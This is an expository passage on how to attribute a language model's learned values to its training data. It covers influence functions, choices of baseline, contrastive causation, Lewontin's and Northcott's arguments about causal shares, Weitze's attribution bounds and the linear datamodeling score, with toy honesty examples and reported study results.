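Researchers use several baselines, which can give different results even in a model simple enough to work out by hand. In the earlier toy model, an essay and then a case history each moved a single weight half of the remaining distance to 1, taking it from 0 to 0.75. Suppose also that a typical document would move the weight halfway towards 0.2, and an opposed document halfway towards −1. The table shows seven ways to measure the essay's effect.

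| Comparison | Strength with the essay | Strength in the alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the essay and train for one step fewer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Delete it and use the case history twice | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Replace it with typical text | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Replace it with opposed text | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Give it 1% less weight | 0.75 | 0.7475 | 0.0025 |
| Start from no data and add only the essay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
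| Train the finished model on both documents again, or on the case history alone | 0.9375 | 0.875 | 0.0625 |

The essay is deleted in both of the first two rows, but the run is shorter in the first, while the case history takes the essay's place in the second. A developer who removes a source from a large dataset must also choose between training for less time and repeating other documents. The fifth row multiplied by 100 matches the first, but only because the strength in this model changes in proportion to the essay's weight. The sixth row is one of the comparisons that the Shapley value averages.

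The toy model has no randomness, so running it again would not settle a dispute over which of these rows gives the answer. By the full-table test, the dispute is only about what the question means. One investigator could report that the essay's effect was 0.5 and another that it was zero, and both could have done the arithmetic correctly.

Choosing a baseline leaves part of the question open. Rege argues that an attribution method needs three independent choices: what to change, what happens to the later data, and which result to measure. The change might apply to a document wherever it appears or to one particular use of it. The later data might stay fixed, change for a limited period or change freely. The result might come from the final model or from an earlier checkpoint.

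The result being explained can also be a feature of many training runs. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Whether that example was important depends on whether the result being explained is the average prediction or the spread.

### What influence functions estimate

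Influence functions start from the comparison in the fifth row, a slight change in an example's weight. They come from a branch of statistics that studies how much results depend on individual observations. Let J(θ) be the average loss over all N training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. Now add a small extra weight ε to example zᵢ, so that training minimises J(θ) + εℓ(zᵢ; θ) instead. At the new minimum the slopes have to cancel again. If the weights move by a small amount δ, this requires approximately

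Hδ + ε∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ*) = 0, so δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ*).

To find the effect on the learned value, we take the dot product with the direction that raises the value fastest and divide by ε. The influence of the example is therefore

Iᵢ = −∇m(θ*) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ*).

As in the earlier formulas, m is the strength of the value, ∇m is its slope and ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on the example. H is the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's push on the weights into the distance they would move before the other examples balanced that push. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights down the slope.

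Deleting an example reduces its weight by 1/N, so the formula predicts that deletion would lower the value by Iᵢ/N. This prediction assumes that the value changes linearly as the example's weight falls to zero. The formula also assumes that training has one best solution and has reached it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that neither is normally true of large networks. The curvature matrix H may have no inverse, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Users of the method therefore add a damping term λ, which penalises large movements of the weights, and replace H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹.

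The toy model shows how far the estimate can be from the result of retraining. At the final weight of 0.75, the slope of the essay's loss is −0.25, and ∇m and the curvature are both 1. The influence is therefore 0.25, and the predicted effect of deletion is 0.25/2 = 0.125, half the value in the first row of the table. The case history gets the same score, because the formula uses only the final weights and ignores the order of training. If training had continued until the weight reached 1, both slopes would be 0, and so would both influences, even though the two documents had produced the whole value. Zero would correctly predict the effect of removing one document and retraining for the same length of time, because either document could bring the weight to 1 without the other.

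In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why influence functions predicted leave-one-out retraining so poorly in neural networks. They trained several kinds of small network, deleted one random example at a time and repeated this for 20 examples. They identified five sources of disagreement:

1. The formula describes a change near the finished weights, but retraining starts from the original ones.
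2. Damping keeps the weights close to where they were.
3. The network has not finished learning, so extra training changes it even if no example is removed.
4. The formula treats a curve as a straight line.
5. Software can only approximate the inverse of the curvature.

The first three caused most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues call these "gaps" rather than errors because they are differences between the answers to different questions. The formula came much closer to a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it, an experimenter starts from the finished model and raises its loss on the chosen example, while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data. In contrastive terms, this compares the finished model with a version of itself that has unlearned one example and otherwise changed as little as possible.

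The table gives the correlation between the influence function's predicted change in test loss and the change each procedure produced, for networks that recognised handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Network | Retrain from the original starting weights | Retrain from the finished weights | Unlearn one example, change little else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
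| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are too few to measure the low correlations precisely, but they are clearly lower than those in the last column. Influence functions predicted retraining well in logistic regression, a simpler method whose training problem has one best solution. Bae and colleagues concluded that in neural networks, influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". They also argue that this question is sometimes the better one, because if a network has not finished learning, retraining it without an example partly measures the effect of longer training, not just the effect of removing the example.

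Later work has offered other interpretations of the same formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that it approximates unrolled differentiation, without assuming that the training problem has a single solution. This interpretation is closer to the actual training process, although the formula still estimates the effect of a small change in a training example's weight. Another interpretation compares two ways of training the finished model further. Anyone reporting an influence score therefore needs to say which comparison it is meant to estimate, and a poor match with leave-one-out retraining does not by itself show that the score is wrong.

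### Changing the weight of an example or what it teaches

The difference between these comparisons has practical consequences for engineers. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to choose fine-tuning examples and then changed those examples in several ways. Their main experiments measured abstention, the tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer. They defined the behaviour with 300 sample questions and ranked the training examples for four open models with between one and seven billion weights. They took the same number of examples from each end of the ranking, normally 2.5% of the data. Giving more weight to the "helpful" examples at one end should strengthen abstention, while giving more weight to the "harmful" examples at the other should weaken it. One helpful example was a request for the social security number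 of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer that declined to give one.

They then retrained each model from the same starting point with the same data order. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not help. But when they kept the questions and rewrote the answers, abstention rose if the new answers abstained and fell if they were confident. Both changes were larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote the answers in randomly chosen examples.

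A further experiment tested whether OLMo2-7B, one of the four models, refused harmful requests. The table gives its scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is better. "Chosen" means the examples from the helpful end of the ranking.

| Change to the examples | WJB-Harmful, chosen | WJB-Harmful, random | HarmBench, chosen | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
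| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

The measured contribution of the chosen examples to the model's score on WJB-Harmful varies with the comparison. Compared with deleting them, they raised the score by 0.008, which is smaller than the effect of deleting random examples and could easily be noise. They raised it by 0.458 compared with answers that discourage refusal, and lowered it by 0.088 compared with answers that encourage refusal.

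Moving from deletion to the opposed answers lowers the score from 0.784 to 0.334. The new answers therefore account for nearly all of the 0.458 difference, so it is not a better measurement of what the original answers taught. Luo, Wang and colleagues use influence scores only to decide where to intervene, and say that the effect of rewriting should not count as a test of what the scores predict about reweighting. Their experiment is evidence that some places in a dataset offer more control over a behaviour than others, but it is much weaker evidence that the text originally in those places was responsible for the behaviour.

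Even as evidence about control, the refusal results are mixed. On HarmBench, discouraging refusal in the chosen examples did much more damage than discouraging it in random examples, but on WJB-Harmful the damage was about the same. Encouraging refusal in the chosen examples also lowered the model's XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, because the model refused more harmless requests.

Another of their tests shows how much such a comparison depends on the original text. They chose the examples whose internal representations were most strongly associated with unanswerable questions. Rewriting the answers in these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as it had with the examples chosen by influence. Rewriting them to encourage abstention did little, probably because many of the original answers were already abstentions, so rewriting barely changed them.

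### When only the finished model is available

Many people who investigate a model did not train it. They may have the weights and the training data, but not the training program or any checkpoints. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that this changes what they can ask. An investigator can use the training program to study how its results depend on each example, or checkpoints to study the course of one run. Wei and colleagues write that someone with only the finished model cannot "go back in time" to find out what each example contributed, so they propose asking how sensitive the finished model is to an example.

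To measure this, Wei and colleagues train the finished model further without the example, train it further with all the data, and compare the results. They need the second run because further training usually changes a network even when no example is removed. In the toy model, further training without the essay raises the strength from 0.75 to 0.875. Someone who compared only those two numbers might conclude that the essay had been holding the value back. Further training on both documents instead raises it to 0.9375, so including the essay adds 0.0625, as in the last row of the earlier table. Since the order of the data affects the results, they average over many random orders.

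Wei and colleagues show mathematically that several attribution methods approximate this comparison, including influence functions and the version of TracIn that uses only the last checkpoint. In experiments on tables of data, images and text, methods based only on slopes sometimes predicted the result well at first but became less accurate as further training went on. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the slope methods at their best. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tables, and they concede that in those cases the methods may not resemble further training at all.

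Sensitivity is useful to someone who plans to keep training a model, but it is a poor guide to what the model learned from its past training data. If two runs ended with identical weights, this procedure would give a document the same score after both, even if only one run had used the document early enough for the model to learn from it. Wei and colleagues also mention further training on data the model has never seen. A document can therefore affect what the model would learn next without having contributed to what it has learned so far.

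### Whether some comparisons are privileged

Opponents of the contrastive view can accept that many comparisons are possible but hold that only one, or a limited group, is right. Montminy and Russo, for example, argue that c causes e if some relevant change to c would have led to a significantly different e. Removing c completely is always a relevant change, and other changes are relevant if they fit general norms about what is usual, proper or sensible. These norms reflect human interests but not the particular speaker's, so whether a causal claim is true does not depend on what the conversation is about.

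This rule works well for deciding whether the dialogues were a cause. They were, because deleting them would have eliminated the honesty, even though a replacement would have done nearly as well. But a rule that requires at least one relevant change doesn't determine whether the dialogues contributed 0.8 or 0.3. To get an amount, we need one particular alternative or a way of averaging several. Specifying deletion isn't enough, because the first two rows of the toy table both delete the essay but give different amounts, 0.25 and 0.

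Another candidate is whatever would actually have happened otherwise. Schaffer, in *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010), argues that courts already think in contrasts. To hold someone liable for a breach of duty, a court has to consider a specific replacement for the cause, not just imagine the cause away. For training, this suggests comparing the dialogues with the second set that the developer would have used, which gives 0.3.

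That is the right comparison for judging the developer's decision, since it measures what choosing these dialogues changed. As an account of where the honesty came from, it has the odd consequence that the same dialogues can be worth different amounts in identical models with identical training. If another developer used the same data, seed and settings and got exactly the same weights, but had no second set in reserve, the dialogues would be worth 0.8 in one model and 0.3 in the other. A relativist can accept this, because the two numbers are answers to different questions. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks this comparison uses the single correct baseline.

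Investigators can also choose a comparison based on what they can control. An engineer may reasonably ignore alternatives that nobody could bring about. But people who select pre-training documents control different things from people who design rewards, so this method gives each group a different useful question. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, agrees that causal claims depend on context but thinks contrasting events are not the best way to express that dependence. On his account, the context limits which possibilities count, and a cause has to guarantee its effect within those possibilities. The disagreement matters for a theory of language, but an investigator can avoid most of it by stating the comparison in full.

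The comparison takes some work to state in full, because phrases such as "other dialogues" may be too vague. Suppose one supplier's dialogues would have produced a rate of 0.8 and another's a rate of 0. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that a contrastive claim is well defined only if all the alternatives, or none of them, would have led to the contrasting effect. By that standard, there is no answer to whether using C rather than other dialogues caused the honesty. An investigator could average the two suppliers' rates, which gives 0.4 if they are weighted equally, but would have to decide how much weight to give each.

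Relativism can also seem to allow too many causes, since almost any harmless document counts as a cause when the alternative is bad enough. For example, training on the cookery book rather than a manual of fraud might well have caused the model to be honest, because the manual could have made it dishonest. *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a talk on the theory, raises the general problem that contrasts resolve the difficult cases only if we also have an account of which contrasts are admissible. The relativist can reply that the claim about the cookery book is true, but that it is informative about the manual and not about cookery. It misleads only if someone drops the words "rather than a manual of fraud" and says that the cookery book made the model honest.

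The view helps less with overdetermination. If the alternative is deletion, it gives the same results for the essays and the case histories as leave-one-out and group removal. Someone can specify that alternative, accept the results, and still wonder whether the model learned its honesty from the essays. They are asking which data produced the honesty in the actual training run, and specifying the comparison more carefully will not answer that.

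## The view that there are causes but no shares

People who agree on a comparison may still want to know how much of the model's honesty came from the dialogues and how much from the other documents. This question has no answer on the last of the five views. The essays, the case histories and the dialogues can all be causes of the honesty, and deleting or replacing any of them has a definite effect, but no part of the 0.8 is due to any one of them.

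This view depends on the difference between an effect and a share. Shares are parts of the value's strength, so they must add up to it, but leave-one-out effects need not. The case against shares comes mostly from biology, where people have long asked how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to the environment.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic argument for this view in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he writes, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But suppose one of them only prepares mortar while his partner does all the laying. Comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would then be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thinks it is even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from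 his genes. He argues that when causes interact to produce a single result, nobody can assign amounts to them, even in principle.

The example is simpler if the essays and the case histories are treated as one group, called the documents. The honesty rate is 0.8 with both the documents and the dialogues but 0 with only one of them, so both are needed, as with the bricks and the mortar.

Biologists often use a statistical method called analysis of variance to answer a different question. They calculate how much of a trait's variation across a population goes with differences in genes, how much with differences in environment, and how much with particular combinations of the two. Suppose we did the same with 100 models, of which 50 had learned from the documents and 90 from the dialogues, with no connection between the two. The 45 that had learned from both would be honest. The table gives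 the results for this collection of models and two others.

| Models with the documents | Models with the dialogues | Variation due to the documents | Variation due to the dialogues | Variation due to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The percentages depend on which other models are in the collection. The developer's model could belong to any of these collections with the same weights, so we cannot use the percentages to determine where its honesty came from. Lewontin calls this kind of result local because it holds only for a particular population in a particular range of conditions.

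It also doesn't predict what a change would do. If all 100 models had learned from the dialogues, the documents would account for all of the variation in honesty, but removing the dialogues would still make every model dishonest. Lewontin makes the same point about heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences. A trait can have a heritability of 1 in some population and still change completely when the environment does. Eliminating a source of variation can also increase the total variation. The variance of the honesty rate is 0.12 in the last row of the table, but it would be 0.16 if every model had learned from the dialogues.

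Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction instead, a table of the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. This is the biological counterpart of the outcome table. In his fruit fly example, researchers measured how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. The chromosome that did best at one temperature often did worse than others at another.

He allows one exception, which is when the effects of genes and environment simply add up. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the make-up of the population no longer matters. Likewise, if one group of data always raised a value by 0.3 and another always raised it by 0.5, it would be natural to say that each had contributed that much. The view therefore rules out shares only where data interact, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

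Lewontin warns that such experiments can mislead if they cover too narrow a range, because interactions that look small within that range may be large outside it. For example, Ilyas and Engstrom's accurate predictions were for random deletions of 1% of the examples, so they don't show that effects would still add up if a developer deleted half the data.

Questions about populations can still be worth asking. *The Meaning of "Cause" in Genetics* (Lynch, 2021) distinguishes studies of what causes a trait in an individual from studies of what causes differences within a population. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (2022) examines the dispute between Lewontin and Neven Sesardic and suggests that they have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes. A company with many models might reasonably ask which differences in their training data explain why some are more honest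 than others, but it can't use the answer to divide one model's honesty among its training data.

### A particle and a person

Physicists can often make the division that Lewontin rejects. In his 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the particle's mass, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from its charge. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared and electricity alone by 1 in the same direction, the total is 4, of which gravity contributes 3.

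Sober separates how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. For the particle, gravity contributed 3, and removing it would also make a difference of 3. We can work out both numbers from facts about the particle and the forces on it.

The height of a person, whom Sober calls Jane, cannot be divided into a share from her genes and a share from her environment. Neither would have produced any height without the other. We can ask what difference her genes made, but only by comparing them with other genes she might have had. If we choose those by looking at the rest of the population, the answer depends on other people, who did nothing to make Jane tall.

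Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues that physics and biology don't need different concepts here. He measures the strength of a cause as the actual outcome minus the outcome under some alternative, and argues that the two cases only seem different because people choose different alternatives. In his invented example, a maize plant from an expensive strain grows to 145 cm with the best fertiliser. Its genes have a strength of 145 cm if the alternative is no working genes, and its environment also has a strength of 145 cm if the alternative is an environment in which nothing grows. If the alternative is instead the average of the other options in the example, the strain adds 7.5 cm and the fertiliser adds 45 cm.

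This is a good reply to Sober, but it doesn't show that the effect can be divided into shares. The genes and the environment each have a strength equal to the plant's whole height, and so do the two together. Northcott sees no paradox in this, because no single strength is greater than the total effect.

Within a single update, training resembles the particle. The update formula adds up the contributions of the examples in a batch, so we can say that an essay moved a weight by 0.002 and a dialogue by 0.001. If the step is small, their effects on the learned value approximately add up too.

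Over a whole run, training is more like Jane's growth. In the toy model with a single weight, the case history moves the weight by 0.25 after the essay, but would have moved it by 0.5 if it had come first. The effect of the case history depends partly on the essay, just as Jane's growth at ten depends on how her genes and environment had already shaped her body.

The same thing can happen in physics if we follow a particle for long enough. If gravity is stronger in some places than in others, an electric force can carry the particle to a place where gravity pulls harder. Each force still has a definite size at every moment, but there is no simple answer to how much of the distance travelled each one caused. We could add up the contributions from each moment, as we do for training in the ledger of updates, but the ledger's totals depend on the order of the data.

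### No fixed amount of credit

In a later paper, Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, attacks the assumption that there is a fixed amount of credit to divide. He invents the following figures for earnings:

| | No college | College |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 | 3 |
| White | 3 | 7 |

For a white graduate, going to college made a difference of 4 units to earnings, and being white rather than black also made a difference of 4. These add up to 8, although the graduate earns only 7. For a black graduate, college made a difference of only 1. Northcott concludes that several causes of one outcome can all be strong, or all weak.

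He also argues that the size of a cause, measured separately from its effect, is a poor guide to its strength. Suppose, as he does, that neither the British nor the Prussians alone could have beaten Napoleon at Waterloo. Then each army made the difference between victory and defeat, even if the British had ten times as many soldiers. Similarly, if the documents contained 100 million words and the dialogues one million, the dialogues would still be as necessary for the model's honesty as the documents, so it would be a mistake to divide the credit by counting words.

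Pre-training isn't necessarily the more important cause just because it comes first and gives the model its basic habits. Northcott rejects similar reasoning about history. If an early event raises the probability of a war from 0.1 to 0.2 and a later one raises it from 0.2 to 0.7, the later event was more important. The early event could just as easily have made the larger difference, so an event's position in the chain doesn't show how important it was.

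The answer also depends on exactly what we want to explain. In Northcott's example, a government has 30 possible policies, the threat of an investment strike rules out five radical ones, and a minister picks one of the other 25. The threat may explain why the policy is not radical, while the choice of minister explains why it is this moderate policy and not another. If pre-training similarly ruled out some characters for an assistant and post-training selected one of the rest, there would be no general answer to which stage was more responsible for the assistant's character.

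### Limits on how credit can be divided

Even if no single division is correct, some are clearly wrong. In *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) works out which divisions are acceptable for two causes that occur one after the other, such as two advertisements. Weitze assumes we know what would have happened with every combination of causes, so any remaining disagreement is about how to divide the effect, as in the full-table test.

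Weitze starts with the combined effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with neither cause. Part of it may be an individual effect, which one cause would have had without the other. The rest is joint. It can come from an interaction, or from an indirect effect, where the earlier cause changes the outcome by bringing about the later one. He argues that each cause should get full credit for its individual effect, but that both have a reasonable claim to the joint part. When the earlier cause does not affect whether the later one occurs, the credits are

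ψ₁ = D₁ + λX and ψ₂ = D₂ + (1 − λ)X,

where D₁ and D₂ are the individual effects, X is the interaction and λ is any number from 0 to 1. When there are indirect effects as well, the formula has a separate λ for each kind of joint effect.

He proves that a way of dividing the combined effect has this form exactly when it has four properties:

- Linearity: if we add two outcomes together or change the units, the credits change in the same way.
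- No credit for no effect: a cause gets nothing if it did not or could not occur, or if it could not affect the outcome.
- No blame for no harm: a cause never gets negative credit if it always helps, and helps at least as much when the other cause is present.
- Symmetry of causal changes: a rule must treat bringing about the later cause and preventing it consistently. If it credits the earlier cause for bringing about something good, it must also blame it for preventing something good.

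The first two resemble Shapley's axioms. But Weitze does not require interchangeable causes to get equal credit, so he has no reason to set λ to one half. He recommends reporting the lowest and highest credit each cause could receive, which he calls attribution bounds. The table gives these bounds for the honest model and three earlier examples.

| Causes | Combined effect | Bounds for the earlier cause | Bounds for the later cause |
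|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and dialogues | 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Essay and case history in the toy model | 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Being white and going to college | 5 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Lesson and later admissions of mistakes | 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

Neither the documents nor the dialogues have an effect alone, so the whole 0.8 is joint. Either can be credited with any part of it, as long as the other gets the rest. The bounds are narrower for the toy model, because either text would have had some effect by itself. Those bounds include both the ledger's credits of 0.5 and 0.25 and the Shapley values of 0.375 each. The two methods divide the same interaction differently, and by Weitze's standard neither is mistaken about the facts.

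The last row is the earlier reinforcement learning example. The lesson's lower bound is its effect if the later data stay fixed (−0.05), and its upper bound is its effect if they can change (0.07). The difference is the indirect effect, which we can credit either to the lesson or to the admissions it made more likely.

Weitze's conditions do rule out some ways of assigning credit. Advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if it had no influence. Crediting a model's honesty to the last document it processed would be wrong for the same reason.

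In experiments on people, the bounds can be hard to measure because some of the necessary outcomes combine two histories. An example is what a customer would do without the first advertisement but with the exposure to the second that the first would have produced. No experiment can observe this directly, but Weitze shows that an experiment can still find the bounds if the average joint effects all have the same sign. Such outcomes are easier to observe in training, because a developer can save the data that one model generated and replay them to a model that never had the earlier lesson.

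The bounds still depend on the comparison. If the developer would have replaced the dialogues with the second set, which gives a rate of 0.5 with the documents and 0 without them, the bounds for the dialogues become 0 to 0.3. The bounds also depend on which two causes we choose. If we treat the dialogues as part of the background and divide the honesty between the essays and the case histories, the bounds for each are again 0 to 0.8. So Weitze's method doesn't identify a true share, but it does show how much of a disagreement about credit comes from the freedom to divide joint effects. He found wide bounds in a well-known study of how the framing of information affects people, and tight ones in an early-childhood experiment whose design eliminated most joint effects.

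### Whether something can be more of a cause

Some philosophers think that one thing can be more of a cause than another even if the effect can't be divided between them. If so, the dialogues might be more of a cause of the model's honesty than the essays are, without being responsible for any particular share of it.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, describe a compromise from Alex Kaiserman, who holds that causing an effect is something its causes do together. If Alice and Bob surround a tree, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. For Kaiserman, being a cause is likewise all or nothing, while contribution comes in degrees. He measures a cause's contribution roughly by how close it came to being sufficient for the effect.

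Others measure how close the cause came to being necessary, and the two measures can give different results. Carolina Sartorio illustrates this with two pairs of assassins. In the first, either assassin's bullet would have killed the victim on its own. In the second, the victim died only because both bullets hit. Each assassin in the first pair seems to contribute more than each in the second if we measure sufficiency, but less if we measure necessity. Sartorio argues that there is no general way to resolve such conflicts. With the dialogues in place, the essays and the case histories are like the first pair. The dialogues and the documents as a whole are like the second.

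Baron and colleagues go further and argue that we should do without degrees of causation. In the case of their own paper, one author might have had the idea without which it would not exist, another might have spent the most hours on it, and a third might have written most of the words. These differences can matter when the authors decide whom to thank or who should make the revisions. Calling one author "more of a cause" of the paper would not help them any further.

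They also argue that we can't combine all the measures into one overall ranking. Suppose three measures rank the data sources P, Q and R in the orders P, Q, R; Q, R, P; and R, P, Q. A majority of the measures then ranks P above Q, Q above R, and R above P, so there is no overall order. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that the problem extends beyond majority rule. With three or more items, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into an overall one while meeting three modest conditions: it respects unanimous agreement, compares any two items without regard to the others, and doesn't let one measure always decide.

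The theorem is less damaging when we have numbers instead of rankings. An investigator could score each source on each measure and take a weighted average. But someone would have to choose the weights, and the outcome table does not contain them.

When it seems useful to say that causation comes in degrees, Baron and colleagues suggest looking for something else that does. If two people dump waste in a lake, one may have caused more of the pollution without being more of a cause of it. This works well for pollution because each person's waste adds to the total. It doesn't help with the honest model, since neither the documents nor the dialogues caused more of the honesty than the other.

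In *Degrees of Token Causality*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reply that degrees don't have to be unique to be useful. They cite psychological experiments in which people consistently gave graded judgements about causes. In a study of businesses that dumped waste, some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause, which counts against Baron and colleagues' suggestion that people who give graded judgements might only be expressing uncertainty.

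Illari and colleagues also point out that scientists often have too many causes to consider. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. In another study they cite, people made better decisions in 16 areas when they learned only the cause most relevant to the decision. When they saw the most complex diagrams of causes, they did no better than people with no information. Someone investigating millions of training documents also needs to decide which ones to examine first.

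This is a strong defence of using scores to guide attention, but weaker support for the idea that the scores measure something in the training itself. Suppose winning a prize requires rolling a six and tossing heads. Illari and colleagues report that people rate the six as more of a cause because it is less likely, but would rate the heads higher if either result were enough and both happened. Yet in each case the six and the heads make the same difference to the outcome. People's judgements evidently depend on how unusual each event is, which may be a sensible way to decide what to investigate but does not divide an effect into parts.

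### What would change without shares

An engineer who wants to repair a model would lose very little if there were no shares. To decide what to delete or rewrite, they need to know what each available change would do. Northcott's maize farmer is in the same position. With a fixed budget, she might afford either new seed that adds 2.5 cm to the average plant or new fertiliser that adds 7.5 cm. If the options were different, the seed might add 5 cm and the fertiliser only 3. She should buy the fertiliser in the first case and the seed in the second, even if her present crop is the same in both, so fixed percentages for genes and environment would not help her choose.

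Weitze similarly recommends solving a decision problem directly whenever possible, and points out that the best decision can be clear even when the attribution bounds are wide. Suppose the dialogues and the documents had together produced a dangerous value, with the same numbers as in the honesty example. Deleting the dialogues would remove it, and so would deleting all the documents. The engineer could choose whichever deletion did less harm to the model's other abilities. When there are too many possible deletions to test, the engineer can use Shapley values or influence scores to decide where to start, then retrain the model to check.

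Payment is different because the money has to be divided. To split a fixed sum, the supplier of the documents and the supplier of the dialogues need a rule, and equal shares would be reasonable. They could agree on it before training, as business partners do, without believing that it measures a causal fact. The rule that Luo and colleagues propose for smoking and asbestos could play a similar role in deciding compensation. Without an agreed rule, each supplier could choose the value of λ that gave it the most money, and no result in the outcome table would prove either wrong.

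Proportional blame also requires degrees of responsibility, but these need not come from causation. In an example from Baron and colleagues, one company director loses a million dollars through mild negligence, and another loses a hundred thousand through extreme negligence. We may reasonably blame the second director more for the company's bankruptcy. A supplier who knowingly sold harmful dialogues may likewise deserve more blame than one who failed to notice a problem in some essays, even if the harm depended equally on both. Illari and colleagues, who defend degrees of causation, agree that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

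Finally, people sometimes cite the origin of a value as a reason to doubt it. The best-known argument of this kind is about evolution. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection strongly influenced human values because certain values helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, she argued, it would be a remarkable coincidence for this process to have led people to them. The philosopher David Enoch replies that survival is itself at least somewhat good, so selection for survival would tend to favour values that are roughly correct.

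One could argue similarly that the same training program could have made the honest model deceptive if the data had taught deception, so the fact that it favours honesty is no evidence that honesty is good. This argument requires the whole process that produced the value to be insensitive to whether the value is correct, but it does not require anyone to divide the 0.8 between the documents and the dialogues.

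That condition is hard to meet, because the process includes more than the updates to the weights. The program that makes those updates doesn't respond to whether honesty is good, but the developer may have thought carefully about that question when choosing the essays, and the essays' writers may have had good arguments. Even if an investigator showed that a value had started with science fiction, people might later have examined it and kept it for good reasons. To cast doubt on the value, a critic would have to show that those people would have kept it whether or not it was correct.

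## How strongly training examples interact

If training data did not interact, much of the dispute would disappear, and only the choice of baseline would still matter. Even Lewontin accepts shares when effects add up. Each group would make the same difference whichever other groups were included, and that difference would be both its leave-one-out effect and its Shapley value. Weitze's bounds would narrow to the same number because there would be no joint effect to divide, and merging or splitting groups would not change the totals.

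### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test for additivity by checking how well a sum of scores for individual examples predicts the results of training. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, describe a procedure in which an experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. An attribution method then predicts each result, typically by adding up the scores it gave the examples in the subset. The rank correlation between the predictions and the results is called the linear datamodeling score. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

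The honesty example has only eight subsets, so we can calculate the score by hand. The sum that fits the eight results best is −0.2, plus 0.2 if A is present, 0.2 if B is present and 0.6 if C is present. (The last three numbers are the Banzhaf values, because each group is in half of the subsets.)

| Groups in the training data | Actual honesty rate | Rate predicted by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.2 |
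| A alone, or B alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The score is 0.86, which is high for a table in which no group has any effect by itself. The sum mostly gets the order right but is wrong about particular changes. It predicts that removing A and B from the full dataset would lower the honesty rate from 0.8 to 0.4, but the rate would fall to 0.

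Low scores are also hard to interpret because interactions, random variation between training runs, and poor estimates of the items' effects all lower the score.

### Image classifiers

The best early evidence for additivity came from Ilyas and colleagues, who trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they gave every training image a score, chosen so that the sum of the scores in a half best predicted the result of training on that half. They then tested these predictions on new random halves, training 100 networks on each and averaging the results to remove most of the noise. The correlation between predicted and actual results was above 0.99.

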